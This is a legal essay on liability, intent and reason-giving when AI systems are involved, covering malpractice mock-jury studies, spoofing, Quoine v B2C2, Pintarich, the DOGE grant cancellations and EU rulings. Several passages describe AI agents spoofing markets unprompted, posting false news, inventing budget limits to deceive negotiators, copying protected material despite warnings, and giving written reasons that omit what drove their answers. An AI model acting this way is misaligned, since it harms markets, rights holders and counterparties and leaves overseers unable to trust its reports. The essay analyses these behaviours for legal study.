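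### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Several research teams have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases, because there are few real ones about AI. Tobia and colleagues ran the first such study in March 2020, using a scenario very close to the dosing case. A hospital's AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. Some participants read that the dose was the standard 900 mg every three weeks, and others that it was 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

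Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults. The average ratings were:

| AI advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
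| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In all three groups, a doctor did best by accepting advice to give standard care and worst by rejecting it. When the system recommended an unusual dose, a doctor who rejected it and gave the standard dose had no clear advantage over one who accepted it. The doctor in the dosing case accepted an unusual dose, so the 2023 results suggest that a jury would treat that choice much like giving the standard dose.

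Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication, and the four ratings are in the same order. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

They also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient than the public and rated accepting an unusual dose about as highly as accepting a standard one. This contradicts the common prediction that malpractice law will deter doctors from following unorthodox AI advice. However, the physicians all worked at academic hospitals and may not judge as court experts would.

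Participants knew that the doctor's decision had harmed the patient, so they could infer that a doctor who rejected the system's advice had rejected good advice. This probably favoured doctors who followed the system. In a real trial, the two sides would argue about what the other dose would have done, and a juror might never find out.

The pattern is similar for radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people judged a case in a Brown-led study, and they blamed the radiologist more for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* adds that the effect weakened when participants learned the AI's error rates. That would matter in the dosing case, where the error rates are the doctor's best evidence.

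A follow-up study used two versions of a case in which AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 percent of the mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent for one who had looked twice. The second look made the radiologist seem more careful, although it did not change the outcome for the patient.

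A doctor who spent the hour reading the 60 pages would probably benefit in the same way, even if the reading caught only one error in ten. Clyde & Co advises clinicians to record why they used a tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. Such notes would help a hospital find the system's mistakes, but they would also encourage doctors to spend time on checks that look good in court and do little for patients. Tobia and colleagues point out that many malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, though lawyers negotiating a settlement still have to estimate what a jury would decide.

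## Intent and knowledge

Nobody in the dosing case wanted to hurt the patient, but the family can still win in negligence, which doesn't require intent to harm. Many other claims require a particular state of mind. A person who sells worthless shares commits fraud only if they know that what they say about the shares is false, or don't care whether it is true. Honest traders routinely cancel orders, so under American law a trader who cancels one usually breaks the rules only if they planned to cancel it from the start. A policy that harms one race more than others generally doesn't breach the US Constitution unless officials intended that effect.

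Legal rules about intent and knowledge work if some person had the wrongful plan in mind. But an AI system can now work out a plan that nobody asked for or could understand.

### How courts work out what someone meant

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, ranks four states of mind. A person who wants a result acts with purpose, and one who is practically certain of it acts with knowledge. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a negligent person fails to notice one that a reasonable person would have noticed. Penalties are generally heavier for more deliberate states of mind because people blame a deliberate wrong more than an accident. The defendant in *Morissette v. United States* (1952) had collected rusting bomb casings from an Air Force range in Michigan and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the government had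 abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge hadn't let the jury decide whether he meant to steal.

Judges and juries can't observe a state of mind, so they infer it from what people did, wrote and said. Bathaee notes that intimidating a witness gives a court some reason to infer the defendant's guilt. Computer code can also be evidence of intent. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used a program that placed large orders to move prices and withdrew them before anyone could fill them, a practice called spoofing. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had wanted the program to act "like a decoy". One of the conditions Park had programmed for withdrawing the large orders was that the small orders on the other side had gone through. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld Coscia's conviction, the first for spoofing with a high-speed program.

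A neural network contains no such written conditions. Even if it learned to spoof from past market data, its developer could truthfully testify that nobody had instructed it to.

### Three intent tests

Bathaee argues that opacity defeats three kinds of intent test.

The first, effect intent, is the intent to bring about a particular result. In one commodities case, a judge held that influencing prices had to be the traders' "conscious object", and that knowing they might influence prices was not enough. Bathaee imagines a developer who trains a network to trade shares for profit and gives it news feeds and a Twitter account. The network makes money, but it also withdraws many of its orders and reposts news stories, some of them false, around the time of its trades. One share crashes, the network profits, and investors sue for fraud and manipulation. The developer asked only for profit and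 can't tell what the reposts contributed. Giving the network a Twitter account without limits was probably careless, but that falls well short of intending to mislead anyone.

Basis intent concerns a person's reasons, such as the grounds for a stated opinion. Suppose a bank uses an opaque AI system to value homes, then sells investors securities backed by the mortgages on them, and the valuations turn out to be wrong. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves mistaken, and a bank that trusts its system is sincere. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they formed it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Bathaee thinks claims about such omissions would also fail when the opinion came from AI, because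 investors could never show that the system gave too little weight to, say, floor area.

That seems too pessimistic. Investors would expect a bank that vouches for its valuations to have compared the system's past estimates with actual sale prices, and the bank's records would show whether it had. If it had not, they could sue over that failure without knowing how the system valued any particular house.

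In the dosing case, a doctor who tells the family that the dose seems right because the system has a good record is giving an honest opinion, but one who claims to have checked the reasoning without doing so is lying, however opaque the system is. If the developer advertises 97 correct answers in 100 after its own staff have found that the system is usually wrong about unusual doses, its state of mind is no harder to prove than that of any other company that hides bad test results.

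Bathaee's last category, gatekeeping intent, limits which claims can go forward. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this difference alone did not make the test unconstitutional and that the applicants needed evidence of a discriminatory purpose. It worried that a rule based only on effects would threaten many laws that burden poorer people more.

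Bathaee gives the example of a judge who sentences people with the help of an AI system trained on past sentences. If earlier judges punished black defendants more harshly, the system may do the same by relying on zip codes, which often correlate with race. The judge may be unbiased, and the system has no intentions for a court to examine. A list of the most important variables wouldn't settle the matter, because a zip code might decide one case and make no difference to the next. A defendant who can't point to a discriminatory purpose may also lose before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, in which case no expert would examine the system.

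This is the most troubling of the three failures, but it doesn't affect every discrimination claim. Under the federal Fair Housing Act, for example, tenants can challenge a landlord's screening software by showing that it has an unjustified discriminatory effect.

### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee would adjust the intent tests according to how closely people supervise a system and how transparent it is:

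| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | Courts apply the usual intent tests. | Relying on a system nobody can follow may be evidence of intent. |
| Less supervision | Carelessness in testing, limiting or monitoring the system is enough. | The developer or user bears the risk of what the system does. |

In the Twitter example, investors would no longer have to show that the developer meant to mislead them. The court would instead consider whether it was reasonable to let an opaque system post on its own. Where a decision has to be justified, Bathaee would also shift the burden of proof to a company that used an unsupervised black box. Bathaee would take the system's past accuracy into account, so a company with good records could meet much of this burden without explaining the decision.

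The doctor in the dosing case supervised a black box, which puts the case in the upper right of the table. Bathaee is concerned with people who rely blindly on a system and ignore signs that it is wrong. Following a system with a better record than specialists is hardly evidence of bad intent, so this part of the scale should pose little risk to the doctor.

The lower row is harder to accept. A developer who forgot to restrict a trading system could be liable for the same wrong as Coscia, who ordered a decoy. That may be fair if the developer has to compensate the people who lost money. Sending the developer to prison would be much harder to justify, because criminal courts reserve their heaviest penalties for people who chose to do wrong. Bathaee accepts that adopting the scale would require rewriting a wide range of laws.

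### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

Singapore's highest court had to decide what a company knew when its computer program had made the deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through a program. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off its supply of outside prices, leaving very few offers on the exchange. B2C2's program then offered ether at its fallback price of ten bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. Quoine's platform was automatically closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, and it bought ether for them at that price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms made them irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

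Quoine argued that its customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 couldn't take advantage of it. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) explained that a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. A judge may also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake but didn't, and behaved unconscionably. Both rules were hard to apply because the programs made the contracts, and neither side's staff knew the terms until afterwards.

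The court looked to the person who wrote B2C2's program. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that such a program is bound by the limits its programmer sets and generally does only what the programmer told it to do. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer had tried to profit from that. It considered what the programmer knew from writing the program until the contracts were made, whereas the trial judge had looked only at the time of writing.

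B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set the fallback price to protect the firm when there were few offers on the exchange. Asia Law Network reports that the court found no actual knowledge of a mistake and held that the customers had been wrong about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that the court upheld Quoine's liability by four to one, with Lord Mance dissenting. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

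The majority's approach depends on the program being deterministic, which *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* defines as always giving the same output for the same inputs. But a deterministic program can be unpredictable. Engineers can remove the randomness from a neural network and still not know what it will answer until they run it. B2C2's program was easy to judge because Boonen had personally chosen the price. If a trained system had arrived at ten bitcoin by itself, the court could have examined why B2C2 used the system, but not why anyone picked that price.

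The court left open how the law should treat such systems. It said it was adapting existing law in small steps, and that the legislature might be better placed to make any fundamental redesign. Lord Mance's question would be easier to apply to trained systems, because it doesn't require anyone to have had the price in mind.

### A manager who sets only a profit target

Suppose a fund manager tells an AI trading agent to earn 8 percent in a quarter without saying how. The agent places 400,000 orders in a dozen markets and cancels nearly all of them. No single order looks odd, but together they suggest demand that doesn't exist, and the agent profits from other traders' reactions. The plan is so intricate that the manager could not have followed it even with the full record. The manager sees only a weekly profit figure until a regulator brings a case for market manipulation.

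Under American law, spoofing means bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, and the manager never had that intent. The regulator might instead argue wilful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact very probably existed and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

In the first week the manager has no such belief. Suppose in the third week the compliance department warns that the agent's cancelled orders look like spoofing, and the manager replies that the returns are good and tells the department to stop reporting. The manager now has a serious legal problem, despite understanding no more of the plan than before. Bathaee similarly suggests that a trader who sees a system frequently placing and cancelling orders, suspects spoofing and does nothing may be wilfully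 blind. The warning needs to be fairly specific, because honest high-speed traders also cancel most of their orders.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether anybody warned the manager. A firm without a compliance department would be safer in court than a firm with a good one, at least on this charge. Three recent proposals would change that.

#### Treating the agent as a risk

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of looking for a guilty mind. The people behind the program would have to act reasonably, even where a person who did the same thing would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely. A regulator would then look at the limits the manager set, the tests the firm ran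 and the monitoring it paid for, and having no compliance department would count against the firm.

The manager could argue that nobody could have foreseen this scheme, but that defense is weak because courts assessing foreseeability usually look at the kind of harm, and manipulation by trading programs is a familiar kind. The manager might succeed by arguing that the firm's controls were as good as anyone's. In a case Ayres and Balkin discuss, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters hadn't shown that the company had been careless.

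Ayres and Balkin justify the change by considering why the law protects people who didn't mean harm. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were, since people would otherwise censor themselves for fear of crossing the line. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give an AI program the same protection, because it has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into censoring itself.

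This overlooks the people who use the program. Suppose a newspaper publishes a false story about a senator. If a reporter wrote it, the senator has to prove that the newspaper knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If an AI agent wrote and published it, the senator would apparently have to prove only carelessness. Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent, but their rule would increase the newspaper's duty. Editors might avoid using agents for political stories, much as the Court feared that speakers would avoid controversial topics. Ayres and Balkin would keep the ordinary rules for a person who prompts a model and then chooses to publish the output.

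The case for their approach is stronger for market manipulation, and EU law already works in a similar way. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, regulators can generally penalise orders that give false or misleading signals without proving that the trader meant to mislead anyone. A companion directive only requires member states to criminalise manipulation that is serious and intentional. The manager could therefore be fined in the EU with little argument about state of mind, but a criminal charge would raise the same difficulty as in the United States.

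#### Inferring intent from behaviour

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes intent as a tool that courts use to assign responsibility, and points out that courts have never needed direct access to anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' intent to them.

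Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents behave in ways that courts would take as signs of purpose in a person. In the first experiment, an agent had to build a small web server while the test environment created obstacles such as missing software and blocked permissions. In 50 trials, it changed its methods but never its goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. Nobody told them to deceive each other, but they invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. The results are only suggestive, because 50 trials without a switch are compatible with a true switching rate of about 6 percent, and because an AI coding tool designed and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation with little human direction.

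Gervais and Nay argue that people who deploy AI agents can increasingly be expected to know that the agents will persist and may deceive. Someone who knows this and releases an agent into a high-risk field without safeguards may be reckless, and someone who deliberately avoids testing it may be wilfully blind. Gervais and Nay don't conclude that courts should punish machines or treat them as persons. They list five factors that favour treating an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose: its autonomy, its persistence, its opacity, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, and how risky the setting is. They would sometimes let a court draw an adverse inference against a company that can't explain what its system did.

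The agent's steady pursuit of profit through changing conditions would therefore count as evidence against the manager, along with the lack of testing. The manager could fairly respond that recklessness requires actual awareness, and that an experiment about software licences doesn't show what this manager knew about trading. The manager could also respond that opacity doesn't show intent, because even a scrupulous trading firm would be unable to explain its neural network.

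Another problem with the company analogy is that when courts convict a company of a crime of intent, they can normally point to an employee who had that intent, and here nobody did. Gervais and Nay seem aware of this, since they want criminal law to remain a last resort. They suggest offences of endangerment, which punish people for knowingly creating an unjustifiable danger. Such an offence would describe the manager's conduct more accurately than manipulation does, though prosecutors would still have to prove the manager knew about the danger.

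#### Reading intent from the system's design

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using records of how a system was built and how it ran as evidence about the people responsible for it. The paper treats what the system was trained or told to pursue as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safeguards for care. A reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training, could be direct evidence of intent. If a developer rewarded a system for getting around copyright protection, a court could infer that the developer wanted that result.

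Mukherjee and Chang's main example is an agent that gathers data for a report and creates smaller agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. Its log contains warnings that a source probably infringes copyright, followed by notes that it is proceeding because collecting data has priority. Mukherjee and Chang would treat these warnings as showing that the developer should have known. The user's blame depends on the instructions. Someone who asked for a report on market trends is barely to blame, while someone who told the agent to get past a competitor's access restrictions clearly intended the copying.

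The fund manager looks much more like the first user. Every fund aims to make a profit, so the profit target is almost no evidence of intent. Mukherjee and Chang themselves think that a broad goal with foreseeable bad effects points towards recklessness or negligence. The manager could add that nobody at the firm ever read the log.

A firm's unread AI log has been compared with a company's collective knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. But each piece of that knowledge belonged to a person who could have spoken up, whereas no one has read the log. The log is therefore better evidence that the firm should have known than that it knew, which is enough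 for negligence but not for fraud.

Mukherjee and Chang go too far in suggesting that a developer also has notice of every risk described in its training data. Language models learn from texts about nearly every crime, so by that measure their developers would have notice of nearly every crime. The approach works best against developers, who choose the reward function and can test the safeguards. Courts would also need to penalise firms for not keeping logs, or careless firms would stop keeping them.

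### What written reasoning can prove

Suppose the trading agent's log contains the sentence "Place large orders and cancel them to suggest demand." A prosecutor would want to use it, but it is not a confession by the manager, and its value as evidence depends mostly on who read it and when.

If the manager read the warning in the agent's reasoning log in the third week and let the agent continue, that is strong evidence that the manager knew from then on. This is true even if something other than the logged reasoning produced the orders, because a warning can put a person on notice without accurately describing the system. If nobody read the warning, it is evidence only of what a reasonable firm might have found. A log covering 400,000 orders could run to thousands of pages, so having a copy proves very little about what the manager knew. A short alert sent to a named person would prove much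 more.

A harmless-looking log is weaker evidence that the agent had a lawful plan, since models can leave out what influenced their answers. It can still help the manager, because someone who read and believed the agent's harmless-looking explanations did not intend to manipulate the market. That is a good defence wherever the law requires purpose. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the manager would also have to show that believing the explanations was reasonable.

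The best evidence of intent in these records is usually what people typed. Coscia had to explain what he wanted to a programmer, Park, and the prosecution needed Park's testimony about it. A trader who gave the same request to an AI system would leave the words in the chat history. If the agent proposed the decoy orders and the manager answered "do more of that" in a follow-up message, a court would not need to understand the rest of the plan. A more careful manager who wanted decoys would type only the profit target and avoid reading anything else, and prosecutors would have to show that this ignorance was deliberate.

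## The duty to give reasons for a decision

A court that wants to know what the fund manager intended has to infer it from messages and logs. When a public authority makes a decision about someone, the law often requires the authority to state its reasons, so that the person doesn't have to infer them. Some private companies have the same duty.

Suppose a council refuses a claim for housing benefit because the claimant has too much in savings. Writing down the reason may help the official notice that the file contains no bank statement. It also tells the claimant what to dispute and, if the case reaches court, lets a judge see whether the official applied the right legal limit. The official has to understand the whole case, while the claimant only needs to understand enough to decide whether to object.

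English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and courts also impose one where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that prisoners serving life sentences for murder were entitled to know why the Home Secretary had set their minimum terms, because they could hardly challenge the terms otherwise. In *South Buckinghamshire v Porter* (2004), Lord Brown said that reasons can be short but must be intelligible and let the reader understand why the authority decided as it did on the main disputed issues.

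Courts elsewhere have demanded very different amounts of comprehension. An Australian court demanded the least.

### Whether anyone made a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter in which the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. The officer didn't read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed the letter to a bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had sent the letter in error and he still owed most of the interest.

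In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia thought Pintarich had read the letter in its natural sense, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

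Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the expectation of a human mental process might be fast becoming "an artefact of the past", because government computers already make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter came out of the office's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without reading it, missing a mistake. He found it artificial that the office stood by the letter's payment deadline but disowned the rest.

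The majority's test requires someone to reach a conclusion, but they need to understand very little to do so. An officer who skimmed a system's 60-page recommendation and agreed with it would presumably meet the test. But if nobody considers the case, there may be no decision for the person affected to challenge or for the office to explain. Parliament can prevent this by authorising computers to decide, and Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 Australian provisions that do so.

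Kerr's approach seems better for automated systems, because legal certainty is worth little if people can't rely on an official letter. It would sometimes bind an office to a computer's mistake, although the office could still argue that the decision was legally invalid.

### Reasons that come too late

In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required American agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts they found connect to the choice they made. They must give their reasons when they make the decision, a rule that comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). In that case, the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission relied on principles from earlier court decisions, which the Supreme Court thought did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers offered other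 grounds, but the Court would consider only those the Commission itself had given. The Commission then reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

English courts have a similar rule. In *Ermakov* (1996), a council refused to house a family and later told the court that its real reasons differed from those in its letter. The Court of Appeal didn't accept the new reasons.

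An agency therefore can't let an opaque system decide and then hire experts to justify the decision once somebody sues. It could, however, adopt the system's own 60 pages as its reasons when it makes the decision. A judge would ask whether the pages support the result, but rarely whether they describe what produced it. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the evidence. Judges make an exception for strong signs of bad faith. In 2019 the Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's explanation that he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question first and then looked for a department to request it.

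A reason recorded at the time of a decision can reflect very little thought, as a case from May 2026 shows. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants. They had asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), requesting a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters (The Spokesman-Review, *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*). One of them, Justin Fox, testified that he hadn't defined DEI for the model and didn't know how it interpreted the term (IBTimes UK, *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*). The staff also admitted that they hadn't looked at the grant applications (CBS News, *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*).

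In the case over the Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Judge Colleen McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The Australian tax office was able to disown what its computer had produced, but the US government wasn't. One difference is that DOGE's staff meant to act on ChatGPT's answers. McMahon ruled on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority, so the case doesn't settle whether a chatbot's one-line answer could ever be an adequate reason for a decision.

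### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have a stricter duty to tell applicants what actually counted against them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The regulation implementing the Act rules out vague reasons, such as saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Its official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored.

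One way the commentary describes to choose the reasons is to compare the refused applicant's scores with the average scores of people who only just passed. Suppose those averages are 60 points for payment history and 40 for length of employment, and the applicant scored 35 and 38. The applicant is 25 points short on payment history and two short on employment, so the lender gives payment history as the reason.

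This works because the points add up. In a neural network, the effect of a late payment may depend on hundreds of other details, so it has no fixed number of points. Lenders can use software to estimate each factor's influence, but different tools can rank the factors differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that lenders could not excuse themselves by claiming their algorithm was too complex to understand. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

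A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Under the commentary, a lender can give "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Credit law therefore allows rules that Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive, provided the lender reports them truthfully. American agencies, by contrast, must give reasons that make sense, but judges seldom check whether those are the real reasons.

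### The procedure actually applied

EU law requires both. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, which scores people's creditworthiness automatically, had rated her poorly. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and disclosed a score that suggested very good credit, which was plainly inconsistent with the refusal.

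A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the woman Dun & Bradstreet had scored needed the data used about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone decides something important about them. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its ruling on this right, explains that the company, Dun & Bradstreet, must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm or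 a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. If the company thinks part of the answer is a trade secret, it must show that part to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer sees.

On this approach, 60 pages of expert reasoning would almost certainly fail, even if every page were accurate. The patient in the dosing case probably couldn't use this right, because a doctor made the decision. But if a health insurer automatically refused to pay for the standard dose because the same system recommended half of it, the insurer would have to tell the patient, briefly and in plain language, how the system reached that recommendation.

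A short explanation can be accurate when a decision comes from a formula with ten factors. It may be impossible to give a good short explanation for a large neural network, because any account brief enough for a patient to read leaves out nearly everything the system computed, and somebody has to choose what to include. The judges said that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so a company that can't give an honest short account may have to stop making decisions by machine alone.

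### Systems that change their own rules

EU law requires airlines to send national units booking data about passengers who fly into or out of the Union. The units compare the data with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed this screening but barred self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review.

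The judges relied partly on the directive's wording, which calls for "pre-determined" criteria. They also reasoned that because AI is opaque, it "might be impossible to understand" why a program had flagged someone. Officials would then be unable to review the match properly, and the passenger would be unable to show a court that it was discriminatory. During the administrative procedure, the authorities need not reveal the criteria to passengers, but must make sure that passengers can understand how the criteria and programs work. If a passenger sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the programs, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

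Review is very important because the screening flags many innocent people, as the Court acknowledges in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Suppose 100 of 100 million passengers are dangerous, and the screening catches them all but also flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, and only about one flagged passenger in a thousand would be dangerous. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula doubt that officials can meaningfully examine thousands of false matches. They also say the exact scope of the ban is debatable.

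The ban on self-learning systems is hardest to apply to a neural network that engineers train once and then freeze. Its criteria no longer change, so it isn't self-learning in the sense that worried the judges. But nobody can say why it flags a particular passenger, so the argument about opacity fully applies.

France's Constitutional Council had faced a related question four years earlier, when a group of senators challenged a law that let the administration make individual decisions solely by algorithm. The senators objected that if an algorithm revises its own rules, nobody can determine the rules in advance, and the administration can't know which ones it applied. In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the Council upheld the law on several conditions:

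- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the administration must disclose the algorithm's main features on request. If secrecy prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works, it can't rely on the algorithm alone.
- People must be able to appeal within the administration, which then can't rely solely on the algorithm.
- The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.
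- The administration must master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it applied to them. It therefore can't rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without its control and validation.

A French public health insurer couldn't automate the refusal in the dosing example, because the decision would involve health data. For other decisions, the duty to explain in detail would probably cause more trouble than the ban on self-revising algorithms. An office can easily comply with the ban by freezing a neural network, but it can't explain how the network handled a person's case in the detail the Council requires.

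#### Legal certainty when a system decides

Freezing an AI system gives people some legal certainty because the rule it applies stays the same. But they still can't foresee how that rule will affect them. Two taxpayers with nearly identical finances may get opposite results, even though no published criterion distinguishes them.

An office could fix much of this without making the system understandable. For example, a tax office could let people enter their plans into the same frozen model it uses for decisions and promise to honour the answer, so that taxpayers would know the tax on a sale before agreeing to it. Tax officials in many countries already give binding answers of this kind. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that people may need advice to foresee how the law applies, and a trustworthy prediction is arguably better than most advice.

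The office would have to announce each new version before using it, as legislatures usually do with new laws. The method wouldn't suit passenger screening, since smugglers could keep trying bookings until one passed. The method also wouldn't show the taxpayer whether the tax was lawful, so the office would still have to give reasons.

### A check that any citizen can make

The German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) held that each citizen must be able to "comprehend and verify the central steps" of an election without special technical knowledge. The court based this requirement on the constitution's commitment to democracy, the republic and the rule of law, under which citizens themselves monitor elections. The case concerned voting computers used in some districts in the 2005 federal election, which stored votes only electronically. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, told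 the court that someone with a little technical knowledge and brief training could swap the memory unit in under five minutes.

The court explained in *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009) that neither the official testing the government had pointed to nor other security measures can make up for citizens' inability to check. A printout of the machine's totals isn't enough either. The court let the election stand because nothing indicated that the machines had malfunctioned or been tampered with.

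A neural network might still meet this requirement, which doesn't demand that people understand the machine. The court said that a voting machine could be acceptable if it also recorded each vote in some other way. For example, a machine could print a paper slip for the voter to read before it drops into a box, and anyone could watch officials count the slips. Citizens would need to understand only how the slips are counted.

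The solution works only where there is a simple, independent way to reach the right answer, as there is for votes and for some official calculations, such as a pension based on years worked. Patients have no such way to check the evidence on kidney disease behind the insurer's refusal in the dosing example. The court's objection to the printout still applies to that refusal, because an explanation written by the system that made a decision can't verify the decision, just as a machine's report can't verify its own result.

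### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

The experiments on written reasoning described earlier, in which models often failed to mention a planted hint that had changed their answer, suggest an argument against letting AI systems supply legal reasons at all:

1. The law requires reasons so that the decision-maker thinks properly, the person affected can challenge the decision, and a court can review it.
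2. Reasons serve these purposes only if they are faithful.
3. An AI system's written reasons can leave out what produced its answer, and a reader can't tell when they do.
4. So an authority that hands over such reasons hasn't done what the law requires.

Almost everyone accepts the purposes, and the experiments support the claim about AI systems, though not for every model or task. The claim that reasons must be faithful is more doubtful. It is clearly true under American credit law and under the GDPR, which the Court of Justice reads as requiring the company to explain the procedure "actually applied". It is much less clearly true for American agencies, because courts normally judge an agency's stated grounds on their merits.

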